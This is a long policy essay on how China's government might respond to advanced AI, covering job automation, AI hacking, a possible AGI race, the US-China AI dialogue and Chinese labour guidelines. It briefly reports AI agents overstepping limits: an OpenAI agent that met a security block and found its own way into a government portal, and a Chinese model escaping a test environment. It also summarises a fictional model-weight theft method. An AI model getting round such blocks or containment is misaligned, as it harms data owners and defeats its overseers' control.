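If this view is right, Beijing would encourage automated remote work while managing its adoption. The AI+ opinions already call for the widespread use of agents in software, finance, business services and law, where most work is done on computers. Beijing would keep promoting this through government purchases, model companies and sector plans, and would offer training to people who lost their jobs. Scanlon would expect officials to press employers to keep their staff once layoffs are large. If Chan is right about the leaders' priorities, they would be more likely to allow the layoffs and try to create jobs elsewhere.

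Neither Chan's essay nor Rinehart's article discusses advanced AI hacking, so the prediction here is an inference. If Beijing sees AI as an industrial technology, cyber defence is a market for it. Beijing would set standards and require banks and power companies to protect themselves, and Chinese security firms would sell them the tools. The AI+ opinions call for AI in "cyberspace governance", including real-time handling of risks, but that phrase covers online content as well as network attacks. The inference also leaves out the armed forces and spies. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack, so the market would be at most half of the response.

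If this view is right, the state would supply chips, electricity and money for automated AI research and leave the work to companies. That is roughly what has happened so far. The South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI. The AI+ opinions encourage AI tools for research and development, and officials could easily count a system that runs machine-learning experiments among them. But Chinese companies might race towards AGI even if their government does not, and a badly controlled system would be about as dangerous either way.

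### Whether the priorities are out of date

Nearly all this evidence comes from before the three capabilities were visible. The State Council issued the AI+ opinions before the Remote Labor Index existed, and Chan published his essay before the AI Security Institute reported Mythos Preview's hacking results. The documents show what Beijing wanted from the AI of 2025, but they don't establish how it would respond to the systems available in 2027.

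Some of the wording has already changed. Less than three weeks after Chan's essay, the draft five-year plan included a line on exploring "development paths of artificial general intelligence", in the official English of Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, though Chan had found a passing reference in the 2017 plan. Translating the phrase as "general AI" is still possible but harder to defend here, because the plan's next sentence deals separately with general-purpose language models. The line is only one clause in a very long document, however, and has no target or budget attached.

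Chan held the same view in his April testimony, a month after the plan came out, saying that policymakers' goal was not to achieve AGI. He described China as running several other races, to make models cheaper to run, get people to use them, and put AI into machines. A June podcast from Brookings on which he appeared, *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* (2026), drew a similar contrast between an American lead in agentic models and a Chinese lead in physical AI.

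His testimony also gives a practical reason for these priorities. Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A country this far behind in computing power does better to compete on cost and manufacturing, whatever its leaders believe about AGI. New American models do nothing to relieve China's shortage, so this is a good reply to the charge that the view is out of date. But the shortage explains why Beijing *can't* race, and a government held back only by a lack of chips might start racing once it had them. Chan himself compares China's effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project.

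One of his three signs may also be changing. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. But Chinese laboratories said that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi again praised open source at the conference. Limits on foreign access would not prove that Beijing is racing, because a government worried about criminals using a powerful hacking model would also restrict it. Pooling the companies' computing power would be much stronger evidence of a race, because it is hard to think of another reason to do it.

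The view is weakest on automated AI research, because of Chan's second reason. Coming second is acceptable as long as China can catch up quickly, and the narrowing gap that the AI Security Institute found on cyber tasks suggests that it has been able to. But catching up depends partly on seeing what the leader has done. Chan told the House committee that Chinese laboratories learn from American models by training on their outputs, and that this explains only some of their progress. If an American company kept its best model to itself and used it to build the next one, Chinese laboratories would have no outputs to train on, and the gap could widen with each round. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up makes that possibility harder to dismiss. Chinese leaders who took it seriously could still favor wide use of AI, such as in factory robots, but decide that coming second was no longer acceptable.

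## The view that Beijing would mobilise to match or overtake the United States

Beijing would have a strong reason to race if its leaders came to believe that the first country to automate AI research would keep its lead. They might then treat AI as Mao's government treated the atomic bomb, and put the country's chips, money and best researchers into one state-led effort. Some people who take this possibility seriously think the Party has wanted human-level AI for years, so proof from an American laboratory that it is possible would only speed up an existing project. Others imagine that leaders who had not taken the idea seriously would turn to it late and suddenly.

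### Why waiting could be the costliest choice

The case for racing depends on a feedback loop, in which AI that speeds up research helps to produce better AI, which speeds up research again. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month forecast, quantifies this with a "progress multiplier", the number of months of ordinary algorithmic progress that a laboratory makes in one month with AI's help. In the story's August 2027, the multiplier is 25 for the American side and 10 for the Chinese side, so the Americans pull ahead by 15 months of ordinary progress every month.

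A rival that reached each stage only two months after the leader could still be vulnerable. Two months is a small gap at the ordinary speed of research, but by September 2027 in the story the leader makes a year of progress every week, so the same gap amounts to more than eight years of progress. If the leader's advantage included hacking, the leader might be able to disable the rival's defences before the rival caught up.

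Even a fairly small chance of a permanent American lead can justify a Chinese crash programme, provided the programme would improve China's chances of preventing that lead. An unnecessary programme would waste a lot of money, but a permanent American lead could leave China at the mercy of its main rival.

The Party's version of history also suggests that Beijing would mobilise. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must avoid "creating new historical injustice in AI". In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) connects this with China's official account of its "Century of Humiliation", in which China was too weak to resist foreign powers because it had missed the industrial revolution. Xi was talking about helping developing countries, so the line is only weak evidence of what he fears for China.

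### AGI in Party documents

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) argues that the Party has pursued AGI alongside the wide use of AI. Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, traces the AGI goal through eight years of documents. The State Council's 2017 AI plan called for research on "general" AI models and theory. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that scientists should venture into AI's uncharted territory. Local governments later set up institutes, subsidies and competitions with AGI in their names. A contest in Anhui province drew more than 300 teams in 2023, and in April 2025 Shanghai listed the subfields of AGI it wanted to develop. Johnson thinks the AI+ opinions of August 2025 then made AGI part of long-term national planning.

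Some of these links are weak. Johnson quotes the Chinese term for AGI from the 2017 plan, but then says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it. He also includes a June 2025 industry ministry meeting among these links, but its summary uses the phrase "general large models", which normally means models not built for a single industry, such as DeepSeek's. The AI+ targets that he links to AGI cover products like AI phones.

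He is more convincing on how the two aims fit together. Rinehart took the Politburo's April 2025 study session as a sign that Xi wants applications. But in the official summary (Xinhua, 2025), the call for an orientation towards applications appears in the same sentence as the "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", the Party's term for putting state institutes, companies and money behind a strategic technology. So evidence that Beijing wants AI in factories doesn't show that it is indifferent to AGI, or that it is racing to build it. While chips are scarce, the two aims also compete for them.

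### The state's AGI institutes

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have firmer evidence because they study institutions as well as slogans. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) identifies China's two largest state-funded groups of AGI researchers. One centres on the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Automation. The other links Peking and Tsinghua universities with the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Song-Chun Zhu founded in 2020 after a career at the University of California, Los Angeles.

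Both groups have branches in the same development zone in Wuhan. The Academy's institute and Huawei are bringing AI into the city's companies, while Zhu's group is building a "large-scale social simulator", a model of a city in which millions of simulated people interact. Officials want to use it to predict and manage social problems. The researchers also expect AI to learn from a realistic environment in ways it can't from text, and think this could lead to AGI. They want the AI to have values that suit the Party from the start.

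This is good evidence that the Chinese state pays for research whose stated goal is AGI, but much weaker evidence of a race. Hannas and colleagues report that the Wuhan AI Computing Center had grown to 400 petaflops by September 2024. An Nvidia H100 chip does about one petaflop at the precision commonly used for training, so by that measure the centre matched roughly 400 of them. The city's centres together were due to reach 75 times that capacity in 2025, but they also serve about 2,000 companies and research bodies.

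The institutes are also taking a different technical approach. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic came from large language models, while Zhu's group favours systems that learn from small amounts of data in a realistic setting. If language models proved able to automate research, Beijing would probably get more immediate help from DeepSeek or Alibaba than from the institutes.

The institutes may matter more as lobbyists. According to *AI proposals at Two Sessions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Zhu proposed in March 2023 giving AGI the status of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme behind China's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. He made the proposal as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government but can't commit money. The institute he ran would have benefited, but if leaders decided they wanted a crash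 programme, he would already have made the case for it.

### What the Chinese term means

Much of the argument about Party documents is over the meaning of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which Chan reads in official texts as "general-purpose AI" rather than AGI. Hannas and Chang reject that distinction. They told Kuo in an interview for The Diplomat that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese term and "AGI" used interchangeably. "AGI" often appears in brackets after the Chinese words. The term's origin also supports their reading, since the researcher Pei Wang proposed it as a name for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI.

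The term's origin probably shows what Chinese scientists mean by it, but not what officials mean, because they may use it more loosely. In 2023 the city of Beijing published measures to promote *tongyong* AI. Johnson calls them the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Chan reads them as ordinary support for computing power, data and applications, and finds no expectation that society is about to change radically.

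Sources also disagree about when national leaders took up the idea. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* dates the shift to April 2023, when a Politburo summary promoted general AI for the first time. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* notes that the same summary asked officials to prioritise preventing risks. Trivium China dates the shift to the 2026 five-year plan.

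A commenter in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, another LessWrong discussion, argues that the 2026 mention commits more resources, because superiors usually judge provincial leaders by the goals of a five-year plan. This is a fair point about such plans in general, but the line on AGI sets no target that superiors could use to judge those leaders.

The translation matters mainly for judging how quickly Beijing could react. If officials mean human-level AI, some institutes and budgets already serve that goal, and an American breakthrough would strengthen the case for expanding them. If they mean general-purpose AI, the leadership would first have to adopt a new goal and explain it to a bureaucracy that is busy carrying out AI+. Whether Beijing would race is a separate question, because a government can fund AGI research at a modest pace for years, or start a crash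 programme after a shock without ever having mentioned AGI before.

### A scenario of a Chinese race

*AI 2027* is the best-known account of how such a race might go. Its five authors are mostly AI forecasters and policy people, and they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. The leading American and Chinese companies in the story are the fictional OpenBrain and DeepCent. The authors present it as one possible future and say that events after 2026 could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for when AI will outperform the best human coders, a central step in the story.

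| Step in the scenario | What the step assumes | What sources report by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026: China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, commits to a big AI push | One man's change of mind can redirect the whole system | Xi gave his most detailed AI speech in July, but encouraged open source and announced no race |
| From mid-2026: the state nationalises AI research and gathers chips and researchers in one guarded zone | Companies do better research together, and everyone else can manage with fewer chips | In February Chan saw no sign of a state takeover of companies' data centres |
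| February 2027: Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model | American security can't stop a determined state, and China has the chips to use the model | Not yet due |
| August 2027: China is still behind and considers action against Taiwan | Computing power matters more than central control | Not yet due |

AI 2027 depicts China as mobilising late because it has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power and its leader prefers manufacturing. DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese AI company, is about six months behind OpenBrain, its American rival. That guess has held up fairly well, judging by the gap of four to seven months that the AI Security Institute found on cyber tasks.

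Xi's attention to AI has also grown at roughly the expected pace. In 2026 he attended the Shanghai conference in person for the first time. He ended his speech with an old saying about wise people adapting to change, which Sheehan cautiously reads as a sign that Beijing would change its approach if the technology required it. But Xi also talked about preventing loss of control, and he would be unlikely to announce a crash programme in a speech to foreign guests.

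Pooling would be easier to see, at least in its later stages. The scenario starts with companies sharing research findings, which a government could keep quiet. The state then builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends it more than 80% of China's new AI chips, leaving a shortage that Alibaba and its customers would notice. China's actual five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" for AI, but also for quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

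The theft is the most detailed part of the story. Chinese leaders first hesitate over when to steal the model, because they expect only one chance and a later model would be worth more. They then use an insider's access to copy the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone with enough chips could use to run it. Around 25 servers each leak about 4% of the file, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

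The theft still leaves China behind. By August 2027 DeepCent is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. Hawks in Beijing want to act against Taiwan, which makes most American AI chips, while doves suggest another theft. China also asks the United States about an arms control treaty, without success. So even in this scenario, a fully mobilised government would welcome a deal once it was losing.

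The scenario's account of the United States is closer to reality than its account of China. With AI's help, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. METR's rough estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was a twofold speed-up, which falls between those figures, though METR measured something slightly different. In the scenario, Beijing starts to mobilise in mid-2026, when OpenBrain's speed-up is probably no more than twofold. The real Beijing has had a similar warning, but the evidence reviewed here shows no comparable mobilisation. Its leaders may not believe the estimate, or it may take much more to make them act.

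### When second place would be good enough

The case for racing weakens if the leader soon runs out of improvements. *AI 2027* gives an example in which ordinary research would reach its limits after five to ten years. A laboratory working 100 times faster would get there in 18 to 37 days, and a rival working 10 times faster would need six to twelve months. If China were the rival, it would be far behind for less than a year. This is very different from a permanent lead, though it would still be dangerous if the United States did something irreversible in the meantime.

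Fast imitation of the kind Chan describes would have a similar effect. Secrecy would slow imitation, but people change jobs and basic ideas are hard to contain. Knowing that something is possible also helps a follower avoid some dead ends.

The American lead may also be too small to matter. At the speed METR estimated, a six-month delay amounts to about a year of progress at the old pace. That would hurt Chinese software companies but do little to disarm the country. Better AI must also be put to use in factories, armies and power grids before it changes the balance of power, and China is strong in manufacturing.

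Racing could also make China's position worse. In the scenario, the theft provokes American cyberattacks, and Washington later tightens its chip restrictions. If a chip shortage is holding China back, a programme that worsens the shortage might leave it further behind than waiting would. Chinese leaders could therefore accept the first-mover argument and still decide that a crash programme would not help them.

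### How a race would change the response to each capability

Job losses would matter less to a leadership that thought its survival was at stake. It would be more willing to let companies replace office staff, and to rely on police and modest payments if people protested. But mobilisation could also slow automation, because chips in a guarded research centre would not be available to run office software for businesses such as banks. Beijing would probably rather miss its AI+ targets than take chips away from the race with the United States. Chan, by contrast, predicts that wide use of AI would come first, and Scanlon predicts that officials would slow automation to protect workers.

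Decisive AI hacking would give Beijing a reason to race and a way to catch up. The security services would want the best models for spying on American laboratories, and Chinese laboratories would need much better protection against being spied on themselves. Beijing would also have good reason to stop companies from publishing their strongest models. The Asia Society thinks China's consensus on open release may be less durable than Chinese laboratories believe.

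Automated AI research would bring the largest response. The state would take over the direction of research from companies, deciding who got chips, which experiments to run and which researchers could travel abroad. This would reduce the competition between companies, which helped produce DeepSeek, so leaders would probably want strong proof that automated research worked before acting. An American company with such proof would have good reason to hide it, and Beijing might have to decide based on what its spies could find out.

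## The view that Beijing would accept limits on the most advanced AI

According to the fourth view, Beijing would want limits on the most advanced AI because the Party does not tolerate powerful things that it can't direct. It would want them even if it wasn't losing the AI race, though a government that doubted it could win might also prefer to stop the race. Beijing would have to bargain with Washington over those limits, since the leading laboratories are American.

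### Why a party built on control might hold back

The Party rules by deciding who has power over anything important. It appoints generals, judges and the heads of state companies, and it can dismiss any of them. But it might be unable to shut down an AI system that had copied itself onto servers abroad. A system that followed orders could also be dangerous if the Party leadership did not control it. If a private Chinese laboratory automated its own research, its founder and a few dozen engineers might control something that the leadership did not understand and could not replace. Mishandling such a company would be more dangerous for a general secretary than for an American president, because a general secretary has no safe way to lose power, while a president can leave office safely after losing an election.

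China's AI safety frameworks and its 2026 rules on AI agents already list loss of control as a risk, and Beijing has held back AI products before. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed releasing chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules on generative AI, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But the regulator was worried largely about the content chatbots would produce, and the companies kept training models during the delay. Stopping work on a more capable model would be a much bigger step than delaying a release.

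If China limited only its own AI, it would still be exposed to American systems. In October the state broadcaster reported that an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data in June had met a security block and then found its own way into a government portal. The programme, CCTV's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), also quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that no country wants AI to take over, and that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent a nuclear war that neither wanted. If China's leaders agree with him, they share an interest with Washington that they don't have over trade or Taiwan.

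Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and prioritize them differently. Tse knows both groups well, but their agreement does not commit either government, and the differences could matter a great deal in a negotiation. CNA reports that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable, and expect standards, security assessments and outside testing to contain it. The Party's confidence that it can control AI may weaken the case for limits, because officials who are sure they can manage a dangerous system have less reason to give it up.

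### The talks up to November 2026

After Xi met President Biden near San Francisco in 2023, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, the two leaders affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). It would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

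Trade negotiators have handled many of the talks on AI. An analysis from Fudan University, citing Reuters, predicted that their role would tie the talks to export controls as well as to the governance of AI models. Beijing could then ask for chips in return for accepting limits. But a dispute over tariffs or chips can also delay talks on safety.

During a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent the misuse of AI and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua. He also said they should play to their strengths and not guard against each other, presumably a complaint about American chip controls.

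Each government then published its own list of results. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces the same two things but calls the technology "super intelligence". According to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* (2026), the White House said both countries had agreed to use that term.

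The Chinese list never uses the term "super intelligence". This matters less than it seems to, because Trump uses the term as a name for AI in general. CCTV reports that he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and that on 29 September he ordered the US government to drop the word. So even if Beijing did accept the term, it conceded nothing about machines cleverer than people.

More seriously, nobody has said what the incident channel is for. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. It is also unclear whether the channel exists yet. CCTV quoted Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society as saying he understood it was already running, but in November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two sides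 had agreed to establish.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, speaking in New York on 10 November, said the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. None of this would limit what either country could build. He also said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

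### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

China's official account of the 19 November meeting, published by Xinhua, includes one sentence from Xi on AI. He said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against safety risks, and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The term "super intelligence" appears only in Trump's reported remarks, as one of several areas for cooperation. The only new commitment attributed to both sides is an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", their agreed phrase for the relationship. The account does not mention guardrails or military decisions.

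The American claims come from interviews and press conferences. Trump told NBC the same day that he and Xi had agreed that at least minimal guardrails would be good. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Yet in Shenzhen he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

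Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first point covers every military decision, but the second covers only major actions, which would leave out many drones. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

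Official summaries leave out a lot, so Beijing's silence doesn't prove that Bessent made the agreement up. But state media have reported the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, so Beijing can acknowledge this sort of commitment when it wants to. Xi probably said something general about human control, and Bessent gave it a more exact meaning. Something similar happened in May, when both governments announced "strategic stability" after the Beijing summit. Liu (2026) compared their statements and found that the two governments meant different things by the term.

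It is unclear whether the dialogue's promised November session took place, since neither Xinhua's account nor CNA's analysis of the summit mentions one. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that the chance of talks on AI safety had probably narrowed, because a scandal over Nvidia chips had left Beijing unsure whom to deal with in Washington. New American chip restrictions, announced three days before the meeting, probably also made talks less likely.

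Trump and Xi have another chance to talk at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Tariffs may take up much of their time, since the current truce runs out on 10 January.

### Why Beijing rejected calls to slow down

Less than two weeks before Xi's September visit, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for a slower pace of frontier development. CNA reports that the state newspaper *China Daily* called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. *Global Times*, a nationalist Party tabloid, described it as a "Cold War playbook" directed at China. A foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Some Chinese commentators were also suspicious of the government talks, saying Washington wanted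 them because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

Their main objection is that a pause would freeze the American lead. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and everyone stops training new models for a year. The Americans would still be six months ahead at the end of the year, and China would have lost a year in which it might have caught up. The Americans also have more chips, so they could pull away as soon as the pause ended. During the pause, Beijing would have to trust them not to keep improving unreleased models.

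China has made this argument before. In 1963 it denounced the treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere as a way for the nuclear powers to keep their monopoly, and it exploded its first bomb the following year. It signed the comprehensive test ban in September 1996, less than two months after its own last test, though it has never ratified it. If AI follows the same pattern, Beijing will accept a limit once it has the capabilities it needs.

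The two governments also disagree about whether either country should be ahead. Xi described healthy competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that "fairness" in the relationship ruled out seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an article in a Chinese state media supplement. Bessent told CNBC that America "must stay ahead", and Trump said that whoever wins in AI wins, Frudd reports. A pause that kept the American lead would therefore fit Bessent's stated aim but conflict with Wang's.

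Beijing's objection makes sense only if the gap would otherwise close, or at least not grow. If automated research made the American lead grow every month, freezing it at six months would be a good result for China. So the September rejection is better evidence of what Beijing expects now than of what it would do after such a breakthrough. But Washington would have the least reason to accept a pause just when Beijing began to want one. Both governments would want a pause at the same time only if the Americans had also become afraid of their own systems.

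The editorials did leave some room for a deal. *China Daily* complained that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", and *Global Times* warned that leaving China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI. Both objected to rules written by American companies, but neither statement rules out limits that Beijing helps write.

### Which limits each side could check

Arms control usually depends on verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping its promise without having to take its word. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit missile launchers partly because satellites could count them. Most AI limits are harder to check:

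| Possible limit | What the other side could check | Cost to China |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about serious AI incidents | Very little, since each government decides what to report | Low, apart from embarrassment |
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Almost nothing from outside | Low, since Beijing affirmed it in 2024 |
| Human approval of other military action | Almost nothing from outside | Higher, if the army wants faster decisions |
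| Safety tests before a model's release | The released model, but not models kept inside a laboratory | Fairly low |
| No open release of the most dangerous models | A good deal, because a release is public | High, since free models win users abroad |
| A cap on the computing used to train a model | Large data centres and chip sales, but not what the chips are doing | Depends on where the cap is set |

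The limits China could most easily accept are mostly promises to do what it already intends to do. A promise to require human approval of military action may not be one of these. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions, which human approval could slow. An army could also keep the promise in form only, by having an officer approve whatever the machine recommends. According to CCTV, CNN reported in September that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because of a false AI-assisted report that it was carrying nuclear material. People were involved throughout, and the operation stopped only because an officer took a second look.

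Testing is more promising because Chinese laboratories publish many of their models, which foreign researchers can then test without Beijing's permission. British researchers have already found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could escape a test environment meant to contain it, CNA reports. Chinese testers don't have the same access to the best American models, so an exchange of test results would require more of Washington than of Beijing.

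A cap on training would restrain both countries much more, but it would be much harder to police. Satellite images can show where a big data centre is and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check compliance. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were working on, laboratories would keep records that let inspectors confirm how they had trained it, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips secretly. China would have to account for all its chips, including any obtained in breach of American controls, and let foreigners inspect its data centres.

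The two sides would also disagree about the level of the cap. A high cap would restrain American companies first and would not restrain China until it had enough chips to reach the limit, so Beijing might readily propose one that Washington would reject. Beijing would see a cap low enough to restrain both countries as freezing the American lead, which it objects to. Better training methods also get more out of the same computing power, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap to preserve its effect.

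An incident channel avoids nearly all of this. The governments can set one up before they agree on what an incident is, and neither has to give up a model or let in inspectors. A country also gains little by hiding an accident, whereas secretly breaking a training cap might give it a lead that its rival can't recover from. Each side also has a selfish reason to use the channel. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital network, Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that it hadn't ordered the attack.

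Beijing might not believe the warning or take the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart. Chinese officials would also have to report their own accidents to a rival, possibly before telling the public. Local officials have good reason to hide bad news even from Beijing.

### Which capabilities a deal might cover

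This view has little bearing on automated remote work. Software that does office work doesn't threaten the Party's hold on power the way an uncontrollable system would, and Beijing can regulate employers without Washington's agreement.

Advanced AI hacking is the most likely subject for a modest deal. Both governments would like to keep the best hacking tools away from criminals and to avoid mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack. They could warn each other about incidents and perhaps agree not to publish the most dangerous models. Both would probably keep using such models for their own spying.

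Automated AI research gives the Party its strongest reason to want limits, because it could cause the Party to lose control of the AI systems or of the people who run them. But such limits would be hard to verify, since a laboratory whose AI is designing the next model looks much like any other from outside. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate how much AI was speeding up research, and an inspector from a rival government would probably get less help.

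## Whether job protection holds when automation is cheaper

Scanlon and Chan disagree most directly about office jobs. Scanlon's view implies that Beijing would press employers to keep staff, while Chan's implies retraining and new kinds of work. Beijing has tried some of both since the summer of 2025. Whether job protection would last depends largely on what it costs employers to automate anyway, which is fairly easy to estimate from Chinese labour law.

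### From a private inquiry to public guidelines

In the summer of 2025 He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of economic policy, asked tech companies, banks, carmakers and other large employers how AI could affect their workforces. Some replied that AI could create jobs over the next several years, but that using it fully could eliminate 30% or more of their existing roles, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. One person familiar with the exchange said the vice-premier seemed shaken. The 30% figure came from some of the companies about their own workforces, with no date given, and isn't a forecast for the whole economy. Companies hoping for AI subsidies also had some reason to sound ambitious.

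The AI+ opinions, issued that August, already told officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards projects that create jobs. Mint reports that late in the year the labour ministry privately told employers, particularly tech companies with young workforces, not to fire people as they adopted AI. Large layoffs had long needed regulators' approval, but employers now also had to explain them, and some had to prove that AI was not the reason.

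Reports of both the inquiry and the warnings rely on unnamed sources, and the Chinese government did not comment. But in December Beijing's municipal labour bureau published a case with the same message, which makes the warnings easier to believe. The warnings are good evidence for Scanlon's view because they came before any mass layoffs, whereas officials in Wuhan restrained robotaxis only after drivers had complained.

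Coverage in the official trade union newspaper, *Workers' Daily*, was less consistent. It was sympathetic to workers but did not amount to a campaign against automation. In January 2026 one of its commentaries called the fear of replacement a misreading of what AI was doing in traditional industries, and gave the example of nurses who now operate service robots, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. By 5 February its reporters were asking whether an employer could lawfully fire someone whose job AI had taken. *Workers' Daily* also cited a survey by the recruitment company Zhaopin in which 10.3% of workers said their company had "digital employees". Nearly half of these digital employees did customer-facing work, such as hosting livestreams or answering questions.

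The five-year employment plan, which has no numerical target for new urban jobs, came out in June 2026, though The Insider dates it to July. The State Council makes avoiding large-scale unemployment a bottom line in the plan. Officials are to be careful about policies that would clearly shrink employment, assess how major projects affect jobs, and adjust them if the effects are bad. The plan also calls for a warning system for the regions, industries, companies and groups of workers most at risk, and a system to detect and handle job risks from AI.

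The plan also promises to continue AI+, and its paragraph on AI is mostly about creating jobs. Huang points out in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* that the plan also prioritises stable employment in labour-intensive industries. Nearly all these instructions are for governments, so a ministry planning a subsidy for office automation would have to consider possible job losses, but an insurance company buying the software would not.

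### What the October guidelines require

In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a document on AI and employment. The State Council's General Office signed the 18-point guidelines on 16 October and published them a week later, almost nine months after the ministry's promise.

Press accounts differ on how binding they are. The summary at the top of NDTV Profit's article says companies "must" assess job losses and notify affected staff, but the article itself says that employers are "encouraged" to give notice. UDN's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業* contains the same contradiction. Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, is closer to the Chinese text from the State Council, which says the following:

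| Measure | Instruction in the Chinese text | Effect on a private employer |
|---|---|---|
| "Unemployment buffer period", with advance notice and help in changing jobs | Encourage companies to explore it | None, unless the company chooses to take part |
| Caution in labour-intensive industries | Manage the scope, intensity and pace of AI use prudently, and reduce the impact on workers as far as possible | Indirect, through officials who approve or fund projects |
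| Risk assessment in fields subject to market-access review | Assess the risk to jobs during the review, if a project could cause a large employment shock | Possible delays or conditions |
| Risk assessment in other fields | Carry it out in light of actual conditions | Depends on local officials |
| Career advice, training and job referrals | Provide them to eligible workers whom AI has displaced | No duty; local governments provide them |
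| Unemployment insurance | Pay eligible insured workers in full and on time | No new duty |
| Wages, rest and workplace safety | Urge companies to meet their legal obligations | No new duty |
| Monitoring and contingency plans | Add AI to the existing system for preventing mass unemployment | None directly |

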